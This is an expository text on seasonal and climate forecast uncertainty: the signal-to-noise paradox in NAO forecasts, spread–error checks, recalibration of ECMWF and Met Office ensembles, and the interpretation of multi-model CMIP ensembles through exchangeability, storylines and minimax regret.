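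Chance and model error can also act together. Suppose a model responds at two thirds of the correct strength, which by itself gives an RPC of 1.5 if the total variances are right. If chance then raises the observed correlation by half, the RPC becomes 2.25. This combination is more likely to appear when researchers study the periods with the highest skill.

The evidence for a weak response to El Niño in early winter is stronger than the evidence for any particular RPC for the winter NAO. The weak response appears in all 16 systems and in a comparison with 71 winters. The high RPCs for the NAO come mainly from recent decades, and the longer ECMWF records do not reproduce them. It seems likely that many models have too little signal, but that the largest published ratios overstate the shortfall.

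The explanation that models have too much noise has less support, since Comer's figures for the Met Office system imply that removing the supposed excess would make the ensemble members vary too little. Roberts and Vitart found the clearest excess spread in polar stratospheric winds more than about three weeks ahead, but there too the RPC was close to 1 in the longer record.

More start dates would help separate model error from the effects of small samples, and Roberts and Vitart suggest that they may be a better use of computer time than more ensemble members. Weisheimer and colleagues recommend detailed studies of the few winters that contribute most, to see whether the models missed a real process. Forecasts of future winters would also provide a direct test. If a model's signal is too weak, enlarging it by a factor estimated from past winters should make new forecasts more accurate.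 If the high RPC was due to luck, the same correction will exaggerate the predicted swings and make the forecasts less accurate.

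## Ensemble spread as a measure of forecast uncertainty

After deciding how far to trust a model's signal, a forecaster still has to say how uncertain the forecast for next winter is. The obvious measure is the ensemble spread. Forecasters use it to support the four claims in the table, each of which needs something that the one above it does not.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| This model's runs diverge by a certain amount | Enough members, all produced in the same way |
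| The forecast error will typically have a certain size | Also a match between spread and error in past forecasts |
| A real outcome has a certain probability | Also an ensemble mean that shifts by the right amount, and the right distribution of members around it |
| This forecast is more certain than usual | Also changes in spread that follow real changes in uncertainty |

A claim about how far the model's runs diverge can be checked without observations. If GloSea5's members typically differ from their mean by 7.7 hPa, that remains true whatever the real NAO does. The other claims are about the real climate, so checking them requires comparing hindcasts with observations.

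### Two checks on the spread

A reliable ensemble gives probabilities that match the observed frequencies. If it gives a 30% chance of a strongly negative NAO in each of a hundred winters, about thirty of those winters should have one.

Twenty or thirty winters contain too few cases with the same forecast probability to test well whether events happen as often as forecast, so forecasters often check two averages instead. Over the whole record, the members should vary as much as the observations, and the average spread should match the mean squared error of the ensemble mean. If the members are exchangeable with the observations, an ensemble passes both checks in the long run.

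The check on spread and error needs a correction for ensemble size. Suppose that the observation and *N* members share a signal, and that each has its own independent noise with variance *V*. Leftover noise in the ensemble mean raises its mean squared error to *V*(1 + 1/*N*), while the spread, calculated by dividing by *N*, averages only *V*(1 − 1/*N*). Dividing one by the other gives

mean squared error ÷ spread = (*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* − 1).

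By this check, the members in the invented table of three winters were much too far apart. The spread and the mean squared error were both 18, but with four members the factor is 5/3, so a spread of 18 implies an error of 30. The factor is 1.08 for 25 members and 1.02 for 100, so it matters less for most modern ensembles.

### Wrong probabilities despite the checks

Roberts and Vitart call an ensemble well-calibrated if it passes both checks, but note that it may still not be perfectly reliable. The checks use averages over all cases, so errors in different cases can cancel.

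Suppose that the NAO is equally likely to be positive or negative every winter, but that its variance is 6 in half of all winters and 26 in the other half. A large ensemble that swaps these two variances still passes both checks, because its average spread and mean squared error are both 16, as are the total variances of the members and the observations. Yet in the quiet winters it gives a 16% chance of an index above +5 hPa when the real chance is 2%, and in the variable winters these two probabilities are reversed.

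A signal that is much too weak can also go undetected. If a very large ensemble passes both checks exactly, its ratio of predictable components (RPC) must be 1, unless its mean does not vary at all. But an ensemble that only comes close to passing can have an RPC far from 1. Suppose the members and the observations each have a variance of 1, the ensemble mean has a standard deviation of only 0.1, and its correlation with the observations is 0.4. The spread, measured as a variance, is then 0.99 and the mean squared error is 0.93. After taking square roots, the spread exceeds the error by only 3%, but the RPC is 4. When the ensemble mean is one standard deviation above average, 54% of the members are above average, while the real chance of an above-average winter is 67%.

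Even a perfect ensemble gives only approximate probabilities, because it has a limited number of members. Tippett, Barnston and Robertson (2007), in *Estimation of Seasonal Precipitation Tercile-Based Categorical Probabilities from Ensembles*, quantified this error for terciles, the lower, middle and upper thirds of the climatological distribution. The simplest method is to use the fraction of members in each third as its probability. If the true probability is *p* and the ensemble has *N* members, this estimate has an error variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. With 24 members and a true probability of one third, the typical error is about 10 percentage points, so a forecaster could easily report 25% or 42%.

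Fitting a bell curve to the members and reading the probability from the curve reduces the typical error to about 7 percentage points, if the members follow a bell curve and the forecaster knows its variance. A forecaster would need about 40 members to do as well by counting.

### SEAS5 is both overconfident and underconfident

When the observed variance of the NAO is set to 1, ECMWF's SEAS5 has a spread of 0.734 and an error variance of 0.894. Multiplying the spread by 26/24 to account for the ensemble having only 25 members raises it to 0.795, which removes over a third of the gap. The members are still too close together, so SEAS5 is overconfident by this test. It also fails the check on total variance, which is only 0.80 for its members, compared with 1 for the observations.

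However, many forecasters would call it underconfident because its RPC is above 1. Bröcker and colleagues point out that "underconfident" then refers to the ensemble mean's correlations, not to errors smaller than the spread implies.

The two descriptions are compatible because the spread measures how far outcomes should fall from the ensemble mean, while the underconfidence refers to how little the mean itself varies. In SEAS5, outcomes fall further from the mean than the spread implies, and the mean varies too little from winter to winter.

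Both faults affect the forecast probabilities. If the variables are roughly normal, then in a winter when the ensemble mean is one standard deviation above average, about 62% of SEAS5's members have an above-average NAO. Given the correlation in the hindcasts, the real chance is about 64%, so the forecast probability is slightly too low. SEAS5 also underestimates the chance of extreme winters, since only 4.7% of all members exceed +1.5 observed standard deviations, compared with 6.7% of outcomes if the observations are normal.

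Forecasters can see the excess caution in a reliability diagram, which plots how often an event happened against its forecast probability. For a reliable system, the line has a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the probabilities were too far from the long-term frequency, and a slope above 1 means they were too close to it. The SEAS5 figures imply a slope of about 1.2 for an above-average NAO.

Strommen and colleagues show that, in a linear statistical model, the signal-to-noise paradox is equivalent to a slope above 1 for every percentile forecast, such as the probability that the winter NAO will be in the upper third of its climatological distribution. The link with the ratio of spread to error is "far less direct", partly because a forecaster can define the upper third separately for the model and the observations. The total variances then don't matter, so the ensemble members can be too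 close together in hectopascals without affecting the slope.

In hindcasts from ECMWF and the Met Office, Strommen and colleagues found slopes that were mostly above 1, but the upper and lower thirds behaved differently. This could mean the real relationship is not linear or the distributions are not normal. If so, multiplying every forecast by one number would not correct both thirds. However, a few winters could produce this difference by chance.

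Chance could also explain SEAS5's apparent overconfidence. With 29 independent winters and normal errors, the long-run error variance could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.56 to 1.6, a range that includes the 0.795 implied by the spread.

### Recalibration

Recalibration uses past forecasts and observations to correct the mean and spread of a new forecast. The standard method is linear regression. The forecaster multiplies the ensemble mean's anomaly by

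Cov(*m*, *y*) ÷ Var(*m*)

and gives the forecast a variance of

Var(*y*) × (1 − Corr(*m*, *y*)²),

which is the part of the observed variance that the ensemble mean does not explain. Siegert and colleagues show that this is the best possible correction under their signal-plus-noise model, provided that the forecaster knows the model's parameters exactly.

For SEAS5, the multiplier is about 1.31, so the predicted swings grow by about a third. The remaining variance is 1 − 0.112, or about 0.89, so the spread grows from 0.73 to 0.89. A forecaster who knew only that SEAS5 was "underconfident" might have narrowed the spread, which would have made the forecast probabilities worse.

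A user may want corrected ensemble members as well as a corrected bell curve. According to Siegert and colleagues, Eade and colleagues (2014) corrected the ensemble mean by regression, then rescaled the members around it to give the signal-to-noise ratio implied by the correlation. Years in which the original members were further apart kept a larger spread, whereas plain regression gives every year the same variance.

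Roberts and Vitart also adjust the ensemble mean and the members' departures from it separately. They choose the two multipliers so that the corrected ensemble passes both checks exactly, including the factor for ensemble size. Their method gives the same answer as regression when the ensemble is very large, but the results differ noticeably with 25 members. In the table, the original variances and error come from Bröcker and colleagues, and the other values follow from the formulas.

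| | Original SEAS5 | Regression | Roberts and Vitart's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier for the ensemble mean | 1 | 1.31 | 1.64 |
| Multiplier for the departures | 1 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Variance of the ensemble mean | 0.065 | 0.112 | 0.174 |
| Spread | 0.734 | 0.888 | 0.826 |
| Total variance of a member | 0.799 | 1 | 1 |
| Spread × 26/24 | 0.795 | 0.962 | 0.895 |
| Mean squared error | 0.894 | 0.888 | 0.895 |

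Regression necessarily gives the smallest error, and it suits a forecaster who wants to issue a bell curve centred on the corrected mean. But if the forecaster rescales the members to fit that curve, they are too far apart to pass the check on spread and error, because 0.962 is larger than 0.888. Roberts and Vitart's method moves some of the variance from the members' departures to the ensemble mean. The error is slightly larger, but the corrected members behave more like possible observations.

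The two multipliers also help identify an ensemble's errors. A multiplier above 1 for the mean indicates too weak a signal, and a multiplier below 1 for the departures indicates too much noise. For SEAS5 both multipliers are above 1, which suggests too little signal and too little noise. This does not fit the explanation that excessive noise causes the paradox, though 29 winters are too few to settle the question.

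### Overfitting

A forecaster has to estimate the multipliers from the same short hindcasts that make the RPC uncertain. For SEAS5, the estimated multiplier is 1.31, and the usual formula for the uncertainty of a regression slope gives a 95% interval of about −0.1 to 2.8. The correct multiplier could be zero, which would mean ignoring the forecast, or more than twice the estimate.

The correction may therefore make the forecasts less accurate. If the true multiplier were 1.31, leaving the ensemble mean uncorrected would add only about 0.006 to the error variance. Using a multiplier estimated from 29 winters would add about 0.03 on average, because the estimate would often be far from 1.31. Recalibrating the mean makes more sense when the shortfall is large, as it appears to be in GloSea5, or when the record is long.

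Roberts and Vitart's results illustrate overfitting. They recalibrated ECMWF's 100-member forecasts for the weeks ahead, deliberately using the same 80 start dates to estimate the multipliers and to examine the results. The RPC became exactly 1 on every day of the forecast, but the skill hardly changed. The multiplier for the NAO's ensemble mean varied between about 0.6 and 1.9 depending on the day, although there is no obvious reason why a model's response to a real signal would triple in strength and then weaken again.

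The spread changed similarly. In the original forecasts it grew smoothly with time, as it should when small differences between runs grow. After the correction it rose and fell irregularly, because the method had copied chance variations in the observed errors. Roberts and Vitart conclude that achieving a perfect RPC in such a short record required some overfitting.

Forecasters can test each correction on cases they did not use to estimate it. Siegert and colleagues did this with GloSea5 by leaving out one winter at a time, estimating the correction from the other nineteen and forecasting the missing winter. They compared regression with a Bayesian method that averages over all plausible parameter values.

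| | Regression | Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|
| Typical swing of the corrected mean (hPa) | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Average standard deviation of the forecast (hPa) | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Average ignorance score | 5.24 | 5.02 |

The ignorance score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability density that a forecast assigned to the actual outcome, so lower is better. A forecast based only on the long-term climate scored 5.46. Compared with that forecast, the Bayesian forecasts assigned about 36% more density to the outcomes, and regression assigned about 17% more.

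The Bayesian method did better because it allowed for uncertainty about the multiplier, so its predictions were less extreme and its distributions wider. In most winters the NAO was near its average, and regression gave the outcome a higher probability density than the Bayesian method did. The Bayesian method's advantage came from the relatively few winters when the NAO was extreme or far from the prediction. The scores have standard errors of 0.4 to 0.6, which are larger than the differences between the scores. The differences are probably less uncertain than that because all the methods forecast the same winters, but they are still weak evidence for choosing one method over another.

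### Using members as scenarios

An energy company might put each member's winter weather into a model of gas demand and treat the results as equally likely scenarios. This is reasonable only if the members are exchangeable with the real winter. Siegert and colleagues conclude that GloSea5's original members should not be used as scenarios for the NAO, because they respond too weakly to the predictable signal, even though their total variance is realistic.

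The size of the error depends on the correction. In a winter when GloSea5's ensemble mean is one standard deviation above average, about 62% of the original members have an above-average NAO. The figures in the table imply that the probability of an above-average NAO is about 78% after regression and 66% with the Bayesian method. The company should give more weight to winters with a positive NAO, but twenty winters of hindcasts are not enough to determine how much more.

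Recalibrating the forecast of one quantity does not correct the forecasts of others. Roberts and Vitart also recalibrated every point on the map separately and then calculated the NAO from the corrected maps. The RPC came close to 1, but the corrected indices did not pass the checks exactly. The variance of an index depends on how pressures at different points vary together, and correcting each point separately does not correct those relationships. A company that needs forecasts of wind in Scotland and temperature in Germany on the same day has the same problem.

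### Changes in spread from case to case

Even if the spread is right on average, a smaller spread than usual doesn't necessarily mean that a forecast deserves more trust, because the spread also varies by chance. With *N* normally distributed members, the typical chance error in the estimated variance is √(2/(*N* − 1)) of the true variance. In the invented table, the spread was 18, 9 and 27 in three successive winters. With only four members, the chance error is 82%, so these differences are almost no evidence that one winter's forecast deserves more trust than another's.

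Chance errors also weaken the relationship between spread and error. The cases with the largest spread include some with ordinary true uncertainty whose members happened to land far apart, so the errors in these cases are on average smaller than expected from the spread. The opposite happens in the cases with the smallest spread. The line of average squared error against spread is therefore flatter than it should be, even for a perfect model. The table gives the approximate slope when the true variance differs from case to case by about 20% of its average.

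| Members | Chance error in the spread | Slope for a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 0.15 |
| 25 | 29% | 0.32 |
| 50 | 20% | 0.49 |
| 100 | 14% | 0.66 |

Tippett and colleagues tested whether using the ensemble spread of each case improved probability forecasts of seasonal rainfall. They used 79 runs of an atmosphere model driven by observed sea surface temperatures, covering December to February in 53 winters. They estimated tercile probabilities over land from 5 to 39 members and compared them with the proportions in a separate group of 40 members. A normal distribution with a fixed variance gave more accurate probabilities than one with a variance re-estimated for each case. A regression method was also more accurate when it used the ensemble mean alone than when it used both the mean and the spread.

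This comparison used the model's own runs as the truth, so model error cannot explain why using the spread did not help. Either the true uncertainty changed little from winter to winter, or the ensembles were too small to measure the changes. Tippett and colleagues found that using the variance helped in artificial data with larger changes in uncertainty, once the ensemble was big enough. The rainfall result therefore applies to ensembles of moderate size and does not show that the uncertainty of real rainfall is constant.

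Siegert and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that year-to-year differences in spread, which Eade and colleagues kept, are worth keeping, but leave the question open for the NAO.

Rupp, Spaeth and Birner (2026) found in *A spread-versus-error framework to reliably quantify the potential for subseasonal windows* that the spread is more useful in some forecasts for the following weeks than in others. They examined days 14 to 46 of ECMWF forecasts that started in the winters from late 2015 to early 2025. They used the height of the 1000 hPa pressure surface, which is closely related to surface pressure. At each place they sorted 50-member forecasts into ten groups by spread, calculated the average squared error in each group and fitted a line to the results.

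At a point in northern Europe, the slope of squared error against ensemble spread was about 0.6, so when the spread was 10 units above average, the squared error was about 6 units above average. Part of this relationship came from the normal change in the weather between early winter and spring, and removing that change lowered the slope to 0.41. In parts of eastern Canada, the slope was close to zero even with 100 ensemble members.

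Rupp and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the atmosphere. Over northern Europe, slow influences can change forecast uncertainty for weeks. For example, after the winds of the polar stratosphere break down, the Atlantic storm track moves towards the equator, northern Europe has fewer storms and the ensemble members stay closer together. Over eastern Canada, forecast uncertainty hardly changes, so most of the variation in spread is due to chance.

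To see how much model error contributed, they repeated the analysis with one ensemble member in place of the observations. The average slope for the Northern Hemisphere was 0.395, almost the same as the 0.391 for real forecasts. On average, a slope well below 1 therefore seems to come from limited ensemble size rather than model error. But the slopes varied more from place to place in the real forecasts, so errors in different regions may partly cancel in this average.

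Averaging the ensemble spread over time can reduce the effect of chance. Rupp and colleagues found that day-to-day changes in spread within a forecast shrank with ensemble size at the rate expected from chance alone. When they averaged the spread over days 14 to 46, even the spread of 10-member ensembles indicated the error better than the daily spread of larger ensembles did.

They also propose correcting the spread towards its long-term average where it is a poor guide. Multiplying the spread's departure from average by the slope does this. With a slope of 0.6, a spread 50% above average would become 30% above average, and with a slope of zero the forecaster would always use the average. They describe dividing by the slope, but that would exaggerate the unreliable changes.

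These results do not contradict the findings on rainfall. Rupp and colleagues studied daily pressure patterns a few weeks ahead, using hundreds of forecasts and mostly larger ensembles. In the North Atlantic, they found a closer link between spread and error near the northern centre of the NAO than near the southern one, so changes in spread may contain some information about the NAO over those weeks.

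The evidence is much weaker for the seasonal NAO. With ensembles as small as SEAS5's 25-member hindcasts, a fixed spread estimated from all the hindcasts together is the safer choice for now. SEAS6's larger hindcasts will roughly halve the chance error in the spread, but forecasters will still have only one observed outcome per winter to compare with it.

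## Spread across different climate models

Every member of a single-model ensemble shares that model's errors, so the spread among the members doesn't measure how wrong the model is. Climate scientists therefore also compare models from different centres. The comparison matters most for projections of the coming century, because hindcasts can't test a model against a climate with far more carbon dioxide than any in the observational record.

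### An ensemble of opportunity

The largest collections of climate models come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments and share the results. Its fifth phase, CMIP5, included more than 40 models from over 20 centres. Such a collection is not a random sample of the ways the climate might respond to greenhouse gases.

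Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2017), in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations*, explain why this is a mistake. Nobody selected the models to cover the range of possibilities. Several centres contribute more than one model, and models from different centres often share components. Statisticians call such a set an "ensemble of opportunity" because it consists of whatever models were available.

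Suppose three models project changes of +2, 0 and −1 in a region's winter rainfall. The average is 0.33. If the centre that produced the +2 model then submits five near-copies of it, the average rises to 1.4, although the copies add no new information about the climate.

To reduce this problem, Sansom and colleagues kept only 13 of the CMIP5 models, with no more than one from each centre and as few shared components as possible. Dropping models discards some information and can't remove the errors common to all models. These errors arise because modellers everywhere work from the same incomplete knowledge and face similar limits on computing power.

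### Internal variability within the spread

Two runs from different models differ partly because the models respond differently to greenhouse gases, and partly because each run has its own internal variability. If the rainfall changes in the example are measured in standard deviations of internal variability, rerunning any one model from a slightly different start typically shifts its result by about 1. If each centre had made only one run, the results of +2, 0 and −1 would be hard to interpret, because three runs of the same model would differ by this much about one time in ten.

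Dozens of runs of each model under the same outside influences make it possible to separate differences in forced response from chance variation. The average of 25 runs has a typical chance error of 0.2, so gaps of 1 or 2 between the models' averages would almost certainly be differences in forced response. By the law of total variance, the total variance is the variance within each model (1) plus the variance between the models' averages (1.56), so differences in forced response make up 61% of the total.

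Hawkins and Sutton (2009) made a split of this kind in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, before many centres had large ensembles. They fitted a smooth curve to each model's temperatures and treated the curve as the forced response and the departures from it as internal variability. Differences between emissions scenarios were a third source of uncertainty. The method's weakness is that a slow internal fluctuation can bend the curve and be counted as part of the forced response.

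In *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (2020), Lehner, Deser and colleagues checked the method against large ensembles from seven models. They estimated its potential error at less than 20% for global averages but up to 50% for some regional quantities, such as temperature in the British Isles.

For winds over the North Atlantic, most of the spread between runs can be internal variability. Blackport and Fyfe (2022), in *Climate models fail to capture strengthening wintertime North Atlantic jet*, calculated the trend in the strength of the winter jet stream from 1951 to 2020 in 303 runs of 44 models. The trends varied widely, but 50 runs of a single Canadian model varied about as much as the full set. Marcet-Carbonell, Donat and Delgado-Torres (2025), in *The role of individual forcings in driving the wave–like recent trends*, found something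 similar for summer circulation patterns around the Northern Hemisphere, using 1,687 runs from 11 models, each with at least ten members per experiment. The patterns in different models' runs overlapped heavily, so the choice of model explained little of the spread.

A large ensemble measures the internal variability of its own model, which may differ from that of the real climate. Internal variability can also change as the climate warms. In a large ensemble studied in *Wide range of possible trajectories of North Atlantic climate*, the spread of sea surface temperatures in the northern North Atlantic more than doubles by the middle of this century. The runs seem to diverge at first because of chance differences in how deeply the ocean mixes, and feedbacks between ocean, air and ice then drive them further apart. Those feedbacks appear to require the fresh water added by global warming.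 The divergence between runs is internal variability by the usual definition, but its size is partly a response to greenhouse gases.

### Averages and storylines

Suppose large ensembles have confirmed the three forced responses of +2, 0 and −1. The multi-model mean of 0.33 is a third of the internal standard deviation, so a map of average changes would show little change in this region. The table gives the chance of an unusually wet or dry outcome (more than one standard deviation from today's average), assuming internal variability follows a bell curve.

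| Basis of the forecast | Wetter than +1 | Drier than −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's climate | 16% | 16% |
| Model with a response of +2 | 84% | 0.1% |
| Model with a response of 0 | 16% | 16% |
| Model with a response of −1 | 2% | 50% |
| Response of 0.33, the average | 25% | 9% |
| All three models, equally weighted | 34% | 22% |

Two of the three models predict marked changes in opposite directions. A planner who relied on the average response would expect dry outcomes to become rarer, even though they become three times as common in one of the models.

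Averaging is appropriate for runs of one model, because each run is a possible outcome under the same forced response. The forced responses of different models, however, are competing hypotheses about a single quantity, and at most one of these three can be right. Equal weighting does preserve the risk at both extremes, but the figures of 34% and 22% depend on giving each model a probability of one third.

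The storyline approach treats the hypotheses separately. Zappa and Shepherd (2017) applied it to European winters in *Storylines of Atmospheric Circulation Change for European Regional Climate Impact Assessment*. They used three physical factors to explain why the CMIP5 models disagreed about the winds: how much faster the tropics warm than the globe as a whole, how much faster the Arctic does, and whether the stratospheric polar vortex strengthens. Each storyline combines particular values of these factors and describes the effects on Europe for a given amount of global warming. The most severe storyline, with strong tropical warming and a stronger vortex, had the largest decrease in Mediterranean rainfall and the largest increase in wind over central Europe. The difference between storylines was as large as the effect of several degrees of global warming.

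Zappa and Shepherd assigned no probabilities to the storylines. Shepherd (2019), in *Storyline approach to the construction of regional climate change information*, defends this choice by distinguishing false alarms from missed warnings. A scientist who reports only changes that most models agree on will raise few false alarms but may fail to warn of a serious risk, and would report nothing in the invented example.

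A water company can use storylines to test whether its reservoirs would cope in each case, but not to decide how much to spend on preparing for one case compared with another. The storylines also come from the same models, so if every model gets a response wrong, none of the storylines will include the correct one.

### What more models would add

Adding a fourth or a fortieth model to the collection might reduce the uncertainty or leave it almost unchanged, depending on how the models relate to the real climate. Statisticians have proposed several descriptions of that relationship.

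Annan and Hargreaves (2011), in *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles*, write two of them as equations. Let *T* be the true climate and *x* the result from one model, with enough runs to average out its internal variability. In the truth-centred reading,

*x* = *T* + *e*,

where *e* is the model's own error, independent of the other models' errors and with variance σ². The models are then like separate thermometers in the same room, and their average becomes more accurate as their number increases. With *n* models, its error variance is σ²/*n*. *Uncertain Climate Forecasts From Multimodel Ensembles* (2010) uses this formula, and acknowledges that it is perhaps optimistic to assume the average of all possible models would equal the true future climate.

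In the exchangeable reading, the real climate is like one more model. Both scatter around a common centre *M*:

*x* = *M* + *e* and *T* = *M* + *d*.

The real climate's departure *d* from the centre *M* has the same variance σ² as a model's. Averaging more models gives a more accurate estimate of *M* but no information about *d*, so the error variance of the average of *n* models is σ²(1 + 1/*n*), which never falls below σ². Siegert and colleagues note that this is a special case of their signal-plus-noise model, in which β is 1 and forecasts and observations have the same average and noise variance.

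The exchangeable reading explains a result that puzzled researchers who assumed a truth-centred ensemble. In *Challenges in Combining Projections from Multiple Climate Models*, Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2010) averaged simulated surface temperatures for 1980–1999 over more and more models and compared the averages with observations. The typical error fell at first but levelled off at more than half the error of a single model. The error of a truth-centred ensemble would have kept falling towards zero, whereas that of an exchangeable ensemble should level off at 1/√2, or 71%, of the single-model error. Annan and Hargreaves compared the same results with artificial ensembles of both kinds and found that the exchangeable one fitted fairly well. Annan called the truth-centred reading "theoretically implausible and observationally refuted" in a 2010 blog post, *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3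 ensemble*.

Supporters of the truth-centred reading could point out that the multi-model mean usually has a smaller error than a typical model. Annan and Hargreaves show that this proves nothing, because it follows from an identity:

average squared error of the models = spread + squared error of their mean.

If the true rainfall change in the invented example were +1, the models' squared errors would be 1, 1 and 4, with an average of 2. The spread of 1.56 and the mean's squared error of 0.44 also add up to 2. Because the spread can't be negative, the mean's squared error can't exceed the models' average squared error, whatever the true change is.

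But the exchangeable reading leaves out errors that all the models share. Rougier, Goldstein and House (2013) relaxed it in *Second-Order Exchangeability Analysis for Multimodel Ensembles*. *Coexchangeable process modelling for uncertainty quantification in joint climate reconstruction* (2021) explains that their approach assumes only that the models are exchangeable with one another in their averages, variances and covariances, and that the real climate has the same covariance with every model. The real climate may lie further from the centre than the models do. Sansom and colleagues give its departure from the centre a variance of κ²σ², where κ (kappa) is at least 1, so the error variance of the average of *n* models becomes σ²(κ² + 1/*n*).

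The table shows the typical error of the multi-model mean under each reading, with σ set to 1 and κ to 1.2, the value Rougier and colleagues suggested for surface temperature.

| Number of models | Truth-centred | Exchangeable | Partly exchangeable, κ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

How the ensemble is interpreted matters far more than how many models it contains. With a hundred models, wrongly using the truth-centred formula would understate the typical error by a factor of ten or more. Some published methods had this fault. Sansom and colleagues show that an influential method from 2005 gave *M* models *M* times as much weight as an exchangeable analysis would, and implied that adding enough models would reveal the future climate to any precision.

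Nobody can estimate κ for the future from data, so an expert has to choose it. Because κ multiplies the models' spread, σ, the allowance for their shared error would be small if they all made the same mistake and therefore agreed closely. Rougier and colleagues guarded against this by adding a further variance that doesn't depend on σ, but that variance is also a matter of judgement.

### Reading the spread as probability

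If 30 of 40 models project a drier summer, counting models gives a 75% chance of one. For an exchangeable ensemble this would be roughly right, and Annan and Hargreaves defend such counting as long as the ensemble is reliable. They checked reliability by ranking the observed value among the models' values at many places. If the real climate is exchangeable with the models, the observation should fall equally often at every rank. They report that CMIP3, the project's third phase, passed fairly well, as did PMIP2, a separate collection of simulations of past climates, when compared with evidence from the last ice age. The ice-age comparison is closer to a test of climate change than a comparison with the recent past.

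*Modelling Complexity* (2011) rejects taking the models' mean as the truth and their standard deviation as the uncertainty, because the models are not equivalent realisations of one process. *Issues in the interpretation of climate model ensembles to inform decisions* (Stainforth, Downing and colleagues, 2007) instead treats the spread as a lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty. If credible models project changes from −1 to +2, a planner can't dismiss anything in that range, but +3 remains possible because a model not yet built might produce it. On this view, the planner can't infer a value's probability from the number of models that project it.

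Agreement between models may not be good evidence for a prediction either. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker examined several arguments for trusting such agreement and found that none of them showed a prediction to be likely just because today's models agree on it. Agreement would be strong evidence if the models would probably have disagreed had the prediction been false, but this is doubtful because the models share errors.

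Other philosophers think that models mainly provide knowledge of what is possible. Katzav (2014) argues in *The epistemology of climate models and some of its implications for climate science and the philosophy of science* that scientists should usually try to show that a scenario is a real possibility and, where they can, how remote it is. Betz (2015) asks in *Are Climate Models Credible Worlds?* whether models can show even that a scenario is possible. Every model contains assumptions that scientists know to be false, such as simplified clouds, so its results need not be possible in the real world. He looks for a way to treat models as imperfect but credible worlds, which would justify the usual practice.

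The most severe criticism concerns structural model error, meaning errors in a model's equations rather than its starting conditions. In a nonlinear system, a model whose equations are very nearly right can still give misleading probabilities. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this by comparing two almost identical equations for the size of a fish population, using a large ensemble started from the correct distribution of initial values. The two equations give nearly the same probabilities at first, but later the slightly wrong one assigns high probability to outcomes that rarely happen.

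Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) reply in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments* that one simple equation can't support such a general conclusion about climate science. Their reply is fair for projections of long-term averages, which follow from limits such as the balance of energy entering and leaving the planet rather than from tracking one path through a chaotic system. It is less reassuring for regional winds, where models with similar physics can respond in opposite directions.

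Those who defend probabilities start from the needs of decision-makers. Suppose a flood barrier costs 3 units and prevents a loss of 10 if the wet model in the invented example is right, but is useless otherwise. Building it reduces the expected loss if the probability of the wet response is above 30%. Anyone who decides by expected loss is therefore acting as if the probability were above or below 30%, even without stating a figure. An explicit estimate from people who know the models' faults seems better than an unstated one.

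Experts can also widen the models' range to allow for errors the models share. In its 2013 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) took the range containing 90% of the models' global temperature projections and called it only "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%. For a bell curve, lowering 90% to 66% amounts to assuming that the real uncertainty is 1.7 times the models' spread. The κ of 1.2 would lower 90% to 83%. Both 66% and 83% count as "likely", but the chance of an outcome outside the range is 34% in one case and 17% in the other.

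Britain's official 2009 climate projections gave probabilities for squares 25 km across, and estimated one model's error partly from how much it differed from other models. In *An assessment of the foundational assumptions in high-resolution climate projections*, Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2015) argue that this step was unjustified because the other models may share the first model's errors.

*Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) cites the IPCC's finding that there is still no universal, robust way to weight the models, and describes minimax regret, a way to choose without probabilities. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been, and the rule is to make the largest possible regret as small as possible. Not building the barrier has a regret of 7 if the wet model is right, while building it has a regret of 3 if one of the others is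 right, so building is the choice with the smaller maximum regret.

An advantage of minimax regret is that duplicate models don't affect the choice. Ten more copies of the unchanged model would reduce the wet model's share from a third to a thirteenth and reverse the decision based on equal weights, but the regrets would stay the same. But one far-fetched model with an enormous flood could determine the choice. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recommends using multiple credible models, each of which may be correct. The method reduces the role of expert judgement but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to judge which models are credible.

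How far to trust a probability should depend on what it describes. In *Can we trust climate models?*, Hargreaves and Annan defend the projection that the world will warm by around 2–4°C over this century, depending on emissions, and that land will warm more than the oceans, but they find little evidence of trustworthy predictions at fine spatial scales. An adjusted probability therefore seems reasonable for global temperature, while storylines or a rule such as minimax regret seem safer for the winter winds over one region.

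### An enlarged projection of the NAO

In the North Atlantic, observed trends have already reached the edge of the models' range or passed it. Blackport and Fyfe found that the winter jet strengthened by 0.52 metres per second per decade from 1951 to 2020, about twenty times the average trend in the models. None of the 303 runs matched the observed trend, and only four reached half of it. For the NAO, two of 300 runs had a larger trend than observed.

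If the real jet were exchangeable with the runs, it would have the largest of the 304 trends only about 0.3% of the time. That figure somewhat exaggerates the mismatch, because the jet was unusually weak around 1951 and its trend since then is larger than any other 70-year trend since 1901. But the observed trends were still outside the models' range for start years from the mid-1920s to the mid-1960s. Blackport and Fyfe suggest that the models may respond too weakly to human emissions or have too little internal variability over many decades.

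A study by Met Office and University of Exeter scientists, published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2025, develops the explanation that the forced response is too weak. Slides by Smith, Dunstone and colleagues (*External forcing of the North Atlantic Oscillation*) and by Smith (*The need to account for model error in prediction, projection and attribution*) describe the work. The scientists compared 31-year averages of the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO) and found that models given the same volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun could respond in opposite ways. The average of 50 runs of the Canadian model CanESM5 had a correlation of 0.67 with the observations, while the average of ten runs of the French model CNRM-CM6-1 had a correlation of −0.48.

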